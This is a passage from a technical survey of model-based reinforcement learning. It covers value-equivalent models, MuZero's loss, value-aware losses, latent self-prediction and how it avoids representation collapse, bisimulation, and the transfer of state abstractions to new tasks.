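Grimm and colleagues argue that this freedom matters when the network is too small to represent the true model. It would matter little if the network could represent the true model and had enough data to find it. The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. A small model has to make some errors, and maximum likelihood doesn't account for which ones affect values.

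They show this in an environment with three states. Every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the agent should stay in state 1 as often as it can. From state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action b with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. But the model can only represent distributions that give states 1 and 3 the same probability. Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right and divides the rest equally between states 1 and 3. Training for value equivalence, with a function that is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, brings the probability of state 1 as close to the truth as the model allows.

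| | Probability of staying in state 1 after a | After b | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3 | 0.4 | b |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5 | 0.4 | a |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of state 1 is about 7.1 if the agent always chooses a and 6.1 if it always chooses b, so an agent that plans with the maximum-likelihood model chooses the worse policy. No model in this class is exactly value equivalent, because none can give state 1 a probability above 0.5. If a led to the three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the class would contain an exactly value-equivalent model, but maximum likelihood would still select a different one, which gives state 1 a probability of 0.3.

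Grimm and colleagues then compared the two methods on three small problems. In the four-rooms problem, an agent crosses a grid of 68 squares to reach a corner that gives a reward. In catch, which has 250 states, it moves a paddle under a falling ball, and in cart-pole it balances a pole on a moving cart. For each problem, they collected a million transitions using random actions, fitted a model to them, used the model to find a policy, and tested that policy in the real environment. They repeated each setting 30 times.

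In four rooms and catch, the models' capacity was limited by the rank of their matrices. A model of rank k has to route every transition through k intermediate clusters, so a low rank forces it to treat many states alike. For cart-pole, the layers of a neural network had a similar limit.

In one set of experiments, on four rooms and catch, 𝒱 contained the true value functions of randomly generated policies. The value-equivalence models did better in every setting, and their lead was largest when the capacity limit was tightest. This comparison somewhat favours them, because an agent in an unknown environment would have to estimate those value functions. A second set of experiments used functions that need no knowledge of the environment: groupings of similar states in catch and four rooms, and randomly initialised neural networks in cart-pole. The value-equivalence models still did better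 in most settings. All three problems are much smaller than Atari games, and the researchers tested each policy on the same reward they had used to build the model.

### Proper value equivalence

A drawback of the 2020 theory is that a model that has to match enough functions must describe the whole environment, including details that no plan depends on. Suppose a television is on in the robot's kitchen. 𝒱 can include a function that assigns 1 to states where the news is showing and 0 to the rest, and a model that matches this function has to predict the television schedule.

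*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by requiring only that every policy in Π has the same value function in the model as in the environment. If the television never affects the reward or the robot's movements, no policy's true value depends on it, so the model may predict any programme. Many different models can therefore qualify even when Π contains every possible policy. The best policy in any of these models is also the best in the environment, because every policy has the same value in both. Matching the values of the deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, is enough to guarantee this.

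Such a model can misrepresent how the environment works. In a version of the four rooms gridworld where the agent can move only up, down, left and right, one such model included many diagonal moves. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

This theory also clarifies what MuZero learns. Grimm and colleagues prove that MuZero's loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence for one policy, the one that collected the data. The proof splits this error into parts that the loss reduces. The loss trains the values of real positions (k = 0) toward the returns that followed them, and the value predicted after K steps in the model (k = K) toward the target after K steps in the environment. The reward terms cover the steps between. The proof relies on an assumption about how value-function errors are spread over states,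 and it simplifies several details of the algorithm.

Predicting one policy's values correctly does not guarantee good planning, because the search also considers other policies. Grimm and colleagues therefore stored MuZero's past policies with their value functions and added a loss for predicting those values too. After 500 million frames on the 57 Atari games, the change slightly improved the median score. A later section covers the separate empirical question of how accurately a trained MuZero model evaluates policies unlike its own.

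### Value-aware losses and randomness

The idea of fitting a model to its effect on values is older than MuZero. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that fitting the full distribution of next states is "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem. A model can fit the data better and still lead to worse decisions, a problem now known as objective mismatch. Their value-aware loss for a state s and action a is

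sup_{V ∈ 𝒱} | Σ_{s′} [ p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ] V(s′) |²,

where p̂ is the model and sup means the largest result for any function in 𝒱. They use the worst case because the agent does not yet know its value function while it is learning the model. As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, if 𝒱 contains all functions that change gradually between nearby states, minimising this loss amounts to minimising a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

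*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes IterVAML, Farahmand's iterative version from 2018, which replaces the worst case with the agent's current value estimate. The agent then alternates between updating the model and updating the values. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that substituting such losses directly into existing algorithms worked well only on easy control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum.

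*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) places IterVAML and MuZero in one family of losses and proves that these losses can select the wrong model when the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples its predictions. In the corridor, suppose the model predicts the doorway with probability q and the rug otherwise, and the true q is 0.8. Training draws one next state from the model and one from the environment, and squares the difference between their values. The average loss is 20 − 15q, which is 8 for the true model but 5 for a model with q = 1. That model always predicts the doorway, so it overestimates the average value of the next state as 10 instead of 9.

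The error arises because the loss also penalises the variance of the model's own predictions, which a model can reduce by making predictions that are too certain. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by estimating the variance from several model samples and subtracting it from the loss. In the corridor, the corrected loss is lowest at the right value, q = 0.8.

MuZero's loss has a further problem with stochastic models because it also trains the value function. If the model samples the doorway when the real robot hit the rug, the loss trains the doorway's value toward the rug's return. Over many samples, this part of the loss pulls both estimates toward the average of 9, and they no longer show that the doorway is better. The variance correction does not fully fix this, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary Bellman-style loss for the values.

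MuZero itself has a deterministic dynamics function, which outputs one next latent state and so has no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic latent model gives the right expected value one step ahead even when the environment is random. In the corridor, that model would output a latent state with a value of 9 that corresponds to neither the doorway nor the rug. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model.

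Deterministic predictions can still mislead an agent over more than one step. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes a game in which the first move leads at random to state A or state C. Moving left then earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and moving right earns the reverse. A player who sees the state before choosing the second move can always earn 1. Suppose a wrong model predicts that the first move always leads to a third state, where both moves earn ½. On data from random play, this model has an expected loss of ¼, while the true model has a loss of ½. An agent using the wrong model would value the game at ½ and choose a guaranteed reward of 0.7 instead. Jiang's loss compares only rewards, whereas MuZero's also includes values and search policies, so the example does not directly apply to the full algorithm.

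In experiments on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss of Voelcker and colleagues gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss for the humanoids but made less difference for the dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with an IterVAML loss did best. IterVAML performed at least as well as MuZero's loss, despite its early reputation for instability.

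### How much rewards can teach

A model trained only on rewards and values learns slowly when they rarely reveal its mistakes. Jiang proves that this can require an exponential amount of data even in a deterministic environment. Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, and pressing either of two buttons always moves the agent to the next room. A faulty model predicts that pressing the left button 20 times in a row leads through secret rooms to a large reward. Random play produces that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the reward loss almost never exposes the fault. A model trained to predict observations would be corrected after the first left press, when the agent arrived in the ordinary second room.

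MuZero's Atari scores are consistent with this weakness. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the human tester scored 4,753. But such games are also hard to explore, and R2D2, which learns from rewards without a model, scored 2,061 on the same game, so rare rewards cannot be the whole explanation. Many later agents add latent prediction, which gives the model something to learn from before any reward arrives. Voelcker and colleagues found that IterVAML was stable without latent prediction but needed it to make real progress on the humanoid tasks.

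Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.5M*, studied a related question using real robot data. They adapted a video generator into a world model for robots that fold laundry, pack boxes and make espresso. Its value prediction estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for failure. They trained one version to predict only this value and another to predict it together with future camera images compressed by a separate network. For comparison, they trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to predict only the value. They trained all three on the same data and tested them on about a million frames from eight tasks. Kendall's tau in the table measures how well the predictions rank situations from worse to better, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

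| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Kendall's tau | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, value only | 0.0838 | 0.7288 | 0.11 |
| Video model, value and future images | 0.0621 | 0.8018 | 0.25 |
| Vision-language model, value only | 0.0683 | 0.7972 | 0.32 |

Adding future images cut the video model's error by about a quarter but made it take more than twice as long. This suggests that a model can learn more about value when it also has to predict what will happen. However, the version that predicted only values may have been at a disadvantage, because the model was built to generate video. The vision-language model came close to the best result without predicting any images. The comparison also measured how well each model estimates value in recorded situations, whereas MuZero's model has to predict how value changes with each action the search considers.

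## How does a model that predicts its own latent states work?

Latent prediction trains a model to predict its own encoding of the next observation. Unlike Dreamer, the model doesn't need a decoder to reconstruct images. It can also learn from experience that contains no rewards, from which MuZero learns little. However, the encoder produces both the input and the target, so training can lower the error by making the encodings less informative.

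### The loss and its trivial solution

Let enc be the encoder and pred the predictor. The model computes

z_t = enc(o_t), ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t),

and the basic loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual encodings:

L_latent = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖².

LeCun's argument for this kind of loss is that a model should not have to predict everything a camera records. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) says the joint-embedding predictive architecture is meant to discard unpredictable low-level detail. If a television in the robot's kitchen shows random static, a model that predicts images makes an error on every pixel of the screen at every step. A latent model can leave the static out of z_{t+1} so that it doesn't add to the loss.

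But the encoder can also leave out everything else. If enc(o) = c for every observation, the predictor only has to output c, and the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0. This is complete representation collapse. Value learning also trains a network toward its own later output, but *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that each target there includes a reward from the environment. L_latent has no term that ties the encodings to anything outside the model.

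### Defences against collapse

The most common defence treats the target as fixed during each update:

L = ‖pred(enc(o_t), a_t) − sg(enc(o_{t+1}))‖².

Training can then move the prediction toward the target, but not the reverse. Many agents also compute the target with a slow copy of the encoder, whose weights at each update might be, for example, 99 per cent their old values and 1 per cent the current encoder's. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so this defence can work only by keeping training from reaching that solution.

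Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bridging State and History Representations* by measuring the rank of the latent states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. On four simulated robots, each latent state had 50 numbers, and the rank started at the full 50. Without a stop-gradient, the rank dropped and the agents earned less reward. On 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds that the agent can only partly see, the slow copy preserved the rank, but a stop-gradient alone did not.

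Contrastive methods change the loss itself by adding wrong answers, called negatives. The model has to pick out the true future observation from a batch of B candidates:

L = − log [ exp f(z_t, a_{t:t+k}, o_{t+k}) / Σ_b exp f(z_t, a_{t:t+k}, o_b) ].

The score f measures how well a latent state and a series of actions match an observation. A constant encoder gives all B candidates the same score, so its loss is ln B, or about 3.9 when B is 50. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) notes the drawback that contrastive methods often need large batches.

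Other methods penalise uninformative encodings directly, without negative examples. VICReg, a method from image recognition, has a variance penalty for any latent number that barely changes across a batch and a covariance penalty for numbers that duplicate one another. The world model PLDM builds on VICReg, and its loss has seven terms that engineers have to balance. A later section covers PLDM's tests in new layouts.

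Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replace these terms with a single constraint called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states toward a standard Gaussian distribution. Testing a 192-dimensional distribution directly is hard, so SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions. For each direction, a statistical test measures how far the resulting numbers are from a bell curve, and SIGReg averages the results. The method relies on a theorem that a distribution is fully determined by its projections in all directions. The complete loss is

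L = L_latent + 0.1 SIGReg(Z),

where Z is the batch of latent states. A constant encoder puts every projection at a single point, which the test penalises heavily. LeWorldModel therefore needs neither a stop-gradient nor a slow copy.

Inverse dynamics adds a second prediction task, in which the model must identify the action the agent took between z_t and z_{t+1}. Constant encodings fail this task because they contain no information about the action. *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents*, a 2018 study of curiosity-driven agents, used forward prediction in a latent space shaped by this task. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) adds an inverse-dynamics loss to a model that also uses SIGReg. The extra loss favours encoding whatever the agent's actions change, so by itself it does little to make the encoder represent a person walking through the room. The task also has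 no single correct answer when several actions have the same effect, such as pushing a wall gently or hard.

Another solution is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it frozen. DINO-WM predicts the features that DINOv2, a vision network trained on about 124 million images, computes from the next observation. Freezing DINOv2 prevents its features from collapsing, but also from adapting to the agent's environment, so if DINOv2 misses a detail that matters there, training the predictor won't recover it. DINO-WM's encodings are also large. Maes and colleagues use about 200 times fewer tokens per observation and report planning up to 48 times faster.

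### TD-MPC2: latent prediction with rewards and values

Rewards and values can also supply the outside reference that latent prediction lacks. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, train an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward predictor and a value predictor together. The model encodes the first observation of a recorded sequence, ẑ_0 = enc(o_0), and then applies the recorded actions one after another, ẑ_{t+1} = pred(ẑ_t, a_t). Its loss is

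L = E Σ_{t=0}^{H} ρ^t [ ‖ẑ_{t+1} − sg(enc(o_{t+1}))‖² + CE(r̂_t, r_t) + CE(q̂_t, q_t) ].

The first term is latent prediction with a stop-gradient. The other two compare the predicted reward r̂ and value q̂ with their targets. CE is the cross-entropy, a loss for classification: the model sorts rewards and values into bins on a logarithmic scale, so the same loss works for tasks with very different reward sizes. The constant ρ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The value target is

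q_t = r_t + γ Q̄(ẑ_{t+1}, p(ẑ_{t+1})),

where p is a learned policy and Q̄ is a slow copy of the value network.

If the encoder collapsed, the first term would be zero, but the model could not distinguish rewarding situations from unrewarding ones, so the other terms would stay high. This protection weakens when rewards are rare, because predicting zero reward is then nearly always right. TD-MPC2 also divides the latent state into groups and rescales each so that its numbers are positive and sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues found this normalisation essential for stable training.

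TD-MPC2 chooses each action by searching over action sequences with MPPI, and some of the candidates come from the learned policy. With one set of hyperparameters, the agent learned faster and reached higher scores overall than DreamerV3 and the model-free agent SAC across 104 continuous-control tasks. The comparison with DreamerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target, because TD-MPC2 also searches before each action and DreamerV3 does not.

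### What self-prediction keeps

Stop-gradients don't remove the trivial solution, so their success needs an explanation. Tang and colleagues study a simple case in which the encoder is a table Φ with one row of k numbers for each state, the predictor is a matrix and the policy never changes. They solve for the best predictor before each small update to the encoder. They prove that, under these conditions, ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training. This matrix determines the lengths of Φ's columns and the angles between them, so columns that start out different cannot shrink to zero or merge.

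The proof uses a property of least squares. The best possible predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the encoder's features, since otherwise a better predictor would exist. The encoder's update follows those errors, so it moves the features at right angles to themselves, rotating them without shrinking them. In experiments on 100 randomly generated problems, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the columns more alike.

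The theory also describes what the encoder learns. A feature assigns a number to every state. It is an eigenvector of the dynamics if its expected value one step later is always its present value times a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. Suppose a robot moves among four squares, two in a kitchen and two in a hall. At each step it has a 0.9 probability of staying in the same room, and it is equally likely to land on the left or right square of whichever room it ends up in. A feature that is +1 in the kitchen and −1 in the hall has an eigenvalue of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A feature that is +1 on the left squares and −1 on the right squares has an eigenvalue of 0, because the robot is equally likely to land on either side wherever it starts.

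Tang and colleagues show that training tends toward the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. In this example, a latent state of two numbers would contain the room and a constant, which always has eigenvalue 1. It would omit the square within the room, even if the robot's cup stood on one specific square. The result assumes that all states are equally common in the data, that the encoder's columns start at right angles and that moves between any two states are equally likely in both directions. Even then, training can stop at a less informative solution.

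World models used in practice also receive the action as an input, which changes what they keep. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to this case. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, one that does nothing and one that switches it on or off. If the agent presses them at random and the predictor doesn't see which, the lamp's present state doesn't help predict its next state, so its eigenvalue is 0. If the predictor does see which button was pressed, the eigenvalue is +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the lamp is perfectly predictable.

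Without action inputs, training ranks features by the square of their average eigenvalue, which is 0 for the lamp. With them, it ranks features by the average of the squares, which is 1. The two are related by

average of squares = square of average + variance across actions,

so action-conditional training gives extra weight to features that actions affect differently. The proof needs further assumptions, including that the policy picks all actions equally often and that every action's dynamics have the same eigenvectors. Khetarpal and colleagues call some of the assumptions in this line of theory strong and impractical. In their tests on grid worlds and classic control problems, the action-conditional version nevertheless did better overall with two different learning algorithms.

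*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) uses similar linear models to compare latent prediction with observation prediction. A model trained to predict observations learns the top k singular vectors of the transition matrix, which are the k features that best approximate the whole matrix. Earlier work had shown that these features are the best choice when the reward could be anything. They match the eigenvectors learned by latent prediction when the dynamics are symmetric, and are often better when they are not. Observation prediction should therefore produce better features when it is the only training signal.

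The ranking changes when the agent also learns values. Latent prediction does not change an encoder that already represents any set of k eigenvectors. If it is the only loss, though, small disturbances drive the encoder away from every set except the top k. Combining latent prediction with value learning therefore allows a solution that contains the eigenvectors the reward depends on, but no one has proved that this solution is stable. Observation prediction keeps pulling the encoder toward the top singular vectors, even if they don't capture the reward.

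Voelcker and colleagues tested both claims on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per setting. When added to value learning, latent prediction did better than observation prediction in three of the five games. When each was used alone, observation prediction was clearly better, and latent prediction failed to learn useful features in several games. Seaquest, which has the rarest rewards, was an exception to the theory because observation prediction worked much better alone than with value learning. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also found that the effect of latent prediction as an extra loss varied, from crucial in some environments to harmful in others.

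### Rewards, latent prediction and bisimulation

Computer scientists defined exactly when a summary of the state is sufficient long before they trained neural encoders. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probabilities of reaching each group of bisimilar states. An agent can merge such states without losing any information that affects its rewards. Two kitchens that differ only in what is on television are bisimilar if the television never affects a robot's movements or rewards.

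Ni and colleagues connect this idea to latent prediction through two conditions. The latent state and action must determine the expected reward, and they must predict the distribution of the next latent state as accurately as the full history does. An encoder that meets both conditions merges only bisimilar states. A constant encoder meets the second condition but normally fails the first.

They also prove that an agent need not predict rewards separately. If the latent state gives the optimal action values Q exactly and meets the second condition, the expected reward follows from

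R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max_{a′} Q(z′, a′) ].

This result supports adding a single latent prediction loss to an ordinary model-free agent. It also clarifies what such a loss adds to MuZero, whose training ensures reward and value predictions but not the second condition. EfficientZero adds a latent prediction loss intended to meet that condition. However, the conditions specify only what an encoder must keep, so an encoder that copies the whole state, including the television, also satisfies them.

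Ni and colleagues compared prediction targets by training the same model-free algorithm with latent prediction, observation prediction or neither. When they added between 16 and 256 channels of random noise to the readings of simulated robots, performance fell much faster with observation prediction than with latent prediction. In the MiniGrid tasks, which have clean observations and give a reward only for success, observation prediction did best and latent prediction came second. Ni and colleagues suggest latent prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards, though none of their experiments used camera images.

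### Replacing Dreamer's decoder

In the earlier experiments with Dreamer, performance collapsed when researchers blocked the image signal and put nothing in its place. Hauri and Zenke remove image reconstruction from DreamerV3 and replace it with latent prediction. In their agent, Dreamer-CDP, a feature extractor turns each image x_t into a continuous vector u_t. A predictor estimates the next vector from the recurrent state, û_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1}), and the new loss is

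L_CDP = − Σ_t cos( sg(u_{t+1}), û_{t+1} ),

which is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Following the theory of Tang and colleagues, they train the predictor with a higher learning rate than the encoder so that it stays close to its best solution.

The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps of experience. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so reaching a new one in 1 per cent of episodes raises the score more than improving the success rate of an old one from 90 to 100 per cent. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier publications.

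| Agent | What the model predicts in addition to rewards | Crafter score (%) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Images | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| DreamerPro | Cluster labels for images and altered copies | 4.7 ± 0.5 | – |
| MuDreamer | Actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP | Encoding of the next image | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |

Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 had similar Crafter scores, with no statistically significant difference, but DreamerV3 collected more total reward. Without L_CDP, Dreamer-CDP's score fell to 3.2 per cent, even though it kept Dreamer's own KL terms, which also train the model to predict its discrete latent state. Removing only those KL terms reduced the score to 6.3 per cent, so the agent needed both. When reward errors could no longer shape the latent state, the score was 12.7 per cent. Latent prediction can therefore largely replace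 reconstruction, at least in this game. Hauri and Zenke suspect that earlier variants fell short because they trained the model to predict Dreamer's discrete, random latent variables, and that MuDreamer did poorly because actions carry little information in Crafter.

Li replaces the decoder of the original Dreamer with a contrastive loss that matches latent states to small patches of future images. The tests covered three simulated robots, with three runs each. On plain backgrounds, the contrastive agent, Dreamer and an agent with a slow target encoder reached similar final scores. With coloured balls bouncing in the background, the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks, while the agent with the slow target encoder barely improved from its starting level. When real video played in the background, the contrastive agent scored far higher than both on every task.

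Li suggests that the agent with the slow target encoder learned to encode the motion of the distractors, which is easy to predict. If so, its representation encoded the wrong information but did not collapse completely. It's less clear why the contrastive loss should avoid the same mistake, since a distinctive background also helps a model pick out the right future. The experiments are small and use an old version of Dreamer. An earlier contrastive variant also did worse than reconstruction on most tasks.

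### Planning toward a goal image

LeWorldModel learns from recordings of observations and actions, without rewards. To give it a task, the user supplies an image of the goal. The model encodes this image as z_g, and the cross-entropy method searches for the actions that minimise

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_H is the last latent state of the rollout. Whether a short distance in latent space means that the goal is really close is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.

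Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and DINO-WM on four tasks. LeWorldModel did best at Push-T, in which the agent pushes a block into a target position, and at Reacher, in which it moves a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in a 3D scene. PLDM and DINO-WM both did better than LeWorldModel at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. The researchers suggest that SIGReg may explain this result, because it spreads the encodings over many dimensions although the agent's position has only two.

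In Push-T, a linear readout from the model's latent state predicted the block's angle with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for DINO-WM and 0.75 for PLDM. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. This fits LeCun's hope that latent prediction favours physical structure over appearance, although insensitivity to colour would be a fault in a task that depended on it.

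### Encodings that vary but omit the controlled object

Preventing collapse ensures that encodings differ, but not that they differ in the right ways. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found a simple environment in which LeWorldModel fails for this reason. A white ball bounces around by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

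After training with SIGReg, the latent states were well spread out. Across pairs of images, the distance between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the white ball's positions, but about 0 with the distance between the red ball's. The white ball's motion was varied enough for the encoder to spread out the latent states, as SIGReg requires, and regular enough to keep the prediction loss low. With four-step plans, the agent succeeded in only 1.1 per cent of episodes.

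Their remedy is a small network that has to recover the objects' bounding boxes from the latent state during training. Each box b consists of a position, a width and a height. The network predicts the sums

Σ_i cos(ω · b_i) and Σ_i sin(ω · b_i)

for several fixed frequencies ω. Because the sums don't depend on the order of the objects, the network need not decide which of several identical balls is which. After training, the engineers can discard it.

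| Task | LeWorldModel: success (%) | With the added network: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One white ball | 1.1 | 92.4 |
| Three white balls | 2.7 | 81.2 |
| Six white balls | 1.9 | 67.2 |
| Push-T | 91.2 | 95.2 |
| Two rooms | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Reacher | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| Moving a cube | 66.4 | 70.0 |

The ball tasks in the table use four-step plans. With eight-step plans, the success rate with the added network fell to 62.1 per cent for one white ball and 13.0 per cent for six. The gains were large only in the ball environments, which the researchers built themselves, and were modest on standard tasks.

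The correlation is also an imperfect measure of the information an encoder retains. It shows how strongly a ball's position affects distances in latent space, which matters when a planner minimises such a distance, but the latent state could still encode the position in a form the correlation misses. On Reacher, the ordinary LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.8 per cent of episodes even though its correlation was only 0.01.

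This remedy makes latent prediction less appealing because someone has to decide in advance which objects matter. Zhu and colleagues took the bounding boxes from the simulator and did not test the method on real scenes. An inverse-dynamics loss needs no such labels and might help the model represent the red ball, since only that ball's movement reveals the action. It would not help the model represent the white ball, which the agent also has to avoid.

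### Predicting latents and observations together

LeCun's argument works best when the unpredictable parts of a scene are also the irrelevant ones, which isn't always the case. A pedestrian's next step is hard to predict but essential to a self-driving car, while a television that repeats the same advertisement is predictable but irrelevant. Voelcker and colleagues tested both unpredictable and predictable distractions in MinAtar. When they added random noise to the observations, latent prediction had a small advantage over observation prediction in some games. When they added the picture of a second, unrelated game, neither method had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing.

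Predicting observations prevents collapse and also makes a model easier to inspect. LeWorldModel predicts latent states, so Maes and colleagues had to train a separate decoder afterwards to view its predictions as images. The images showed the overall scene correctly but lost finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. We can't tell from such images whether the latent state lacked those details or the decoder failed to reproduce them.

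Several recent systems therefore combine the two targets. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains an agent to predict its next latent states, the next observation and short-term values. *Latent-Foresight* (2026) trains an image encoder together with a generative model that forecasts its encodings, so that the encodings become easier to predict. It keeps a reconstruction loss to prevent collapse and adds a second reconstruction loss on images decoded from the predicted encodings.

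*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares such a hybrid with reconstruction alone. The researchers fine-tuned image encoders for 80,000 updates. Some learned only to reconstruct images, while the hybrids also learned to predict the next encoding or the agent's action. The hybrid's decoder also receives past information, which reduces the need to store unchanging details in every latent state. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained the same world model on its encodings for 100,000 updates. For the same amount of training, the hybrid encoders produced better world models. Training on reconstruction alone had left information in the encodings that was hard for the world model to predict. The added loss reduced this information while the encoders were still trained to reconstruct the images.

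## Why should the prediction target affect what carries over to a new task?

Suppose an agent has trained a world model on one task and now faces another with the same dynamics but a different reward. Engineers freeze the model and train only a new reward predictor on its latent states. The agent can then succeed only if those states distinguish between situations with different rewards in the new task. Each prediction target trains the model to separate some situations and allows it to merge others, so the targets should differ in which new tasks they support. This argument comes from the theory of state abstraction, which is older than the neural agents described so far.

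### What an abstraction can merge

A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent treats all states in a group as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges such abstractions in a hierarchy. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the hierarchy's five levels, from bisimulation, the finest, to an abstraction that preserves only the best action. The last column of the table, which follows from the definitions, gives the new rewards for which planning over the old groups is guaranteed to find the best policy.

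| Level | States can share a group only if they have the same | Rewards it is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | Expected reward for each action, and probability of reaching each group | Any reward that depends only on the group and the action |
| Q^π | Value of each action under every policy | The old reward times any number, even a negative one |
| Q* | Value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | The old reward times a positive number |
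| a* | Best action and its value | The old reward times a positive number |
| π* | Best action | None, not even the old reward |

Bisimulation carries over the most to a new reward because its condition on transition probabilities doesn't involve the reward. If the new reward is the same for all states within each group of bisimilar states, those states are still bisimilar.

The other levels lack this protection. Suppose one door leads to a room that gives a reward of ½, and a second door leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 1 or a room that gives 0. The two doors have the same value under every policy, so every level except bisimulation can merge them. If a new task rewards the agent only in the room behind the first door, an agent that has merged the doors can't tell which one to open, even if its abstraction still separates the three rooms.

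The bottom level, the π* abstraction, can fail on the old task because it groups states that share a best action, even if their values are very different. Walsh and colleagues give an example in a grid world whose states also include a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, but it is never the best action. The Q* abstraction keeps the colour and both coordinates, the a* abstraction keeps only the coordinates, and the π* abstraction keeps only the horizontal coordinate. Planning over the π* groups gives a worse policy.

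*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) gives an example of transfer in a grid of three rows and three columns, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for moving right from the middle column into the right one. An abstraction that merges the three squares of each column predicts the correct rewards for every sequence of actions. An abstraction that merges all nine squares wrongly predicts a reward of ⅓ for every move to the right, but it still identifies moving right as the best action. In a second task, a different column gives the reward and a barrier stands in a new place. The agent needs to know its column to decide between left and right, so only the first abstraction is still useful.

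### Where the prediction targets fit

Ni and colleagues connect this hierarchy to what world models learn. They prove that if an encoder predicts rewards and the distribution of the next observation, and updates its latent state one step at a time, it also meets the two conditions for latent prediction described in the previous section. An encoder that meets those conditions also preserves the optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse. They place TD-MPC and EfficientZero at the middle level, which corresponds to bisimulation. They list the level of MuZero, which has no latent prediction loss, as "unknown".

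If a latent state predicts the distribution of observations for every sequence of actions, it also determines the expected value of any reward computed from those observations. An observation model should therefore support the widest range of new tasks, but it must also represent details that are irrelevant to every task.

### Two rooms and a screen

An agent starts in a hall. Moving left takes it to room A and moving right takes it to room B, and it stays in whichever room it enters for the rest of the episode. A screen in each room shows a pattern drawn at random, at every step, from 1,024 equally likely ones. In the old task, the agent earns a reward of 1 in either room, one step after entering. A reward predictor therefore has to use the latent state in the room rather than the direction the agent turned.

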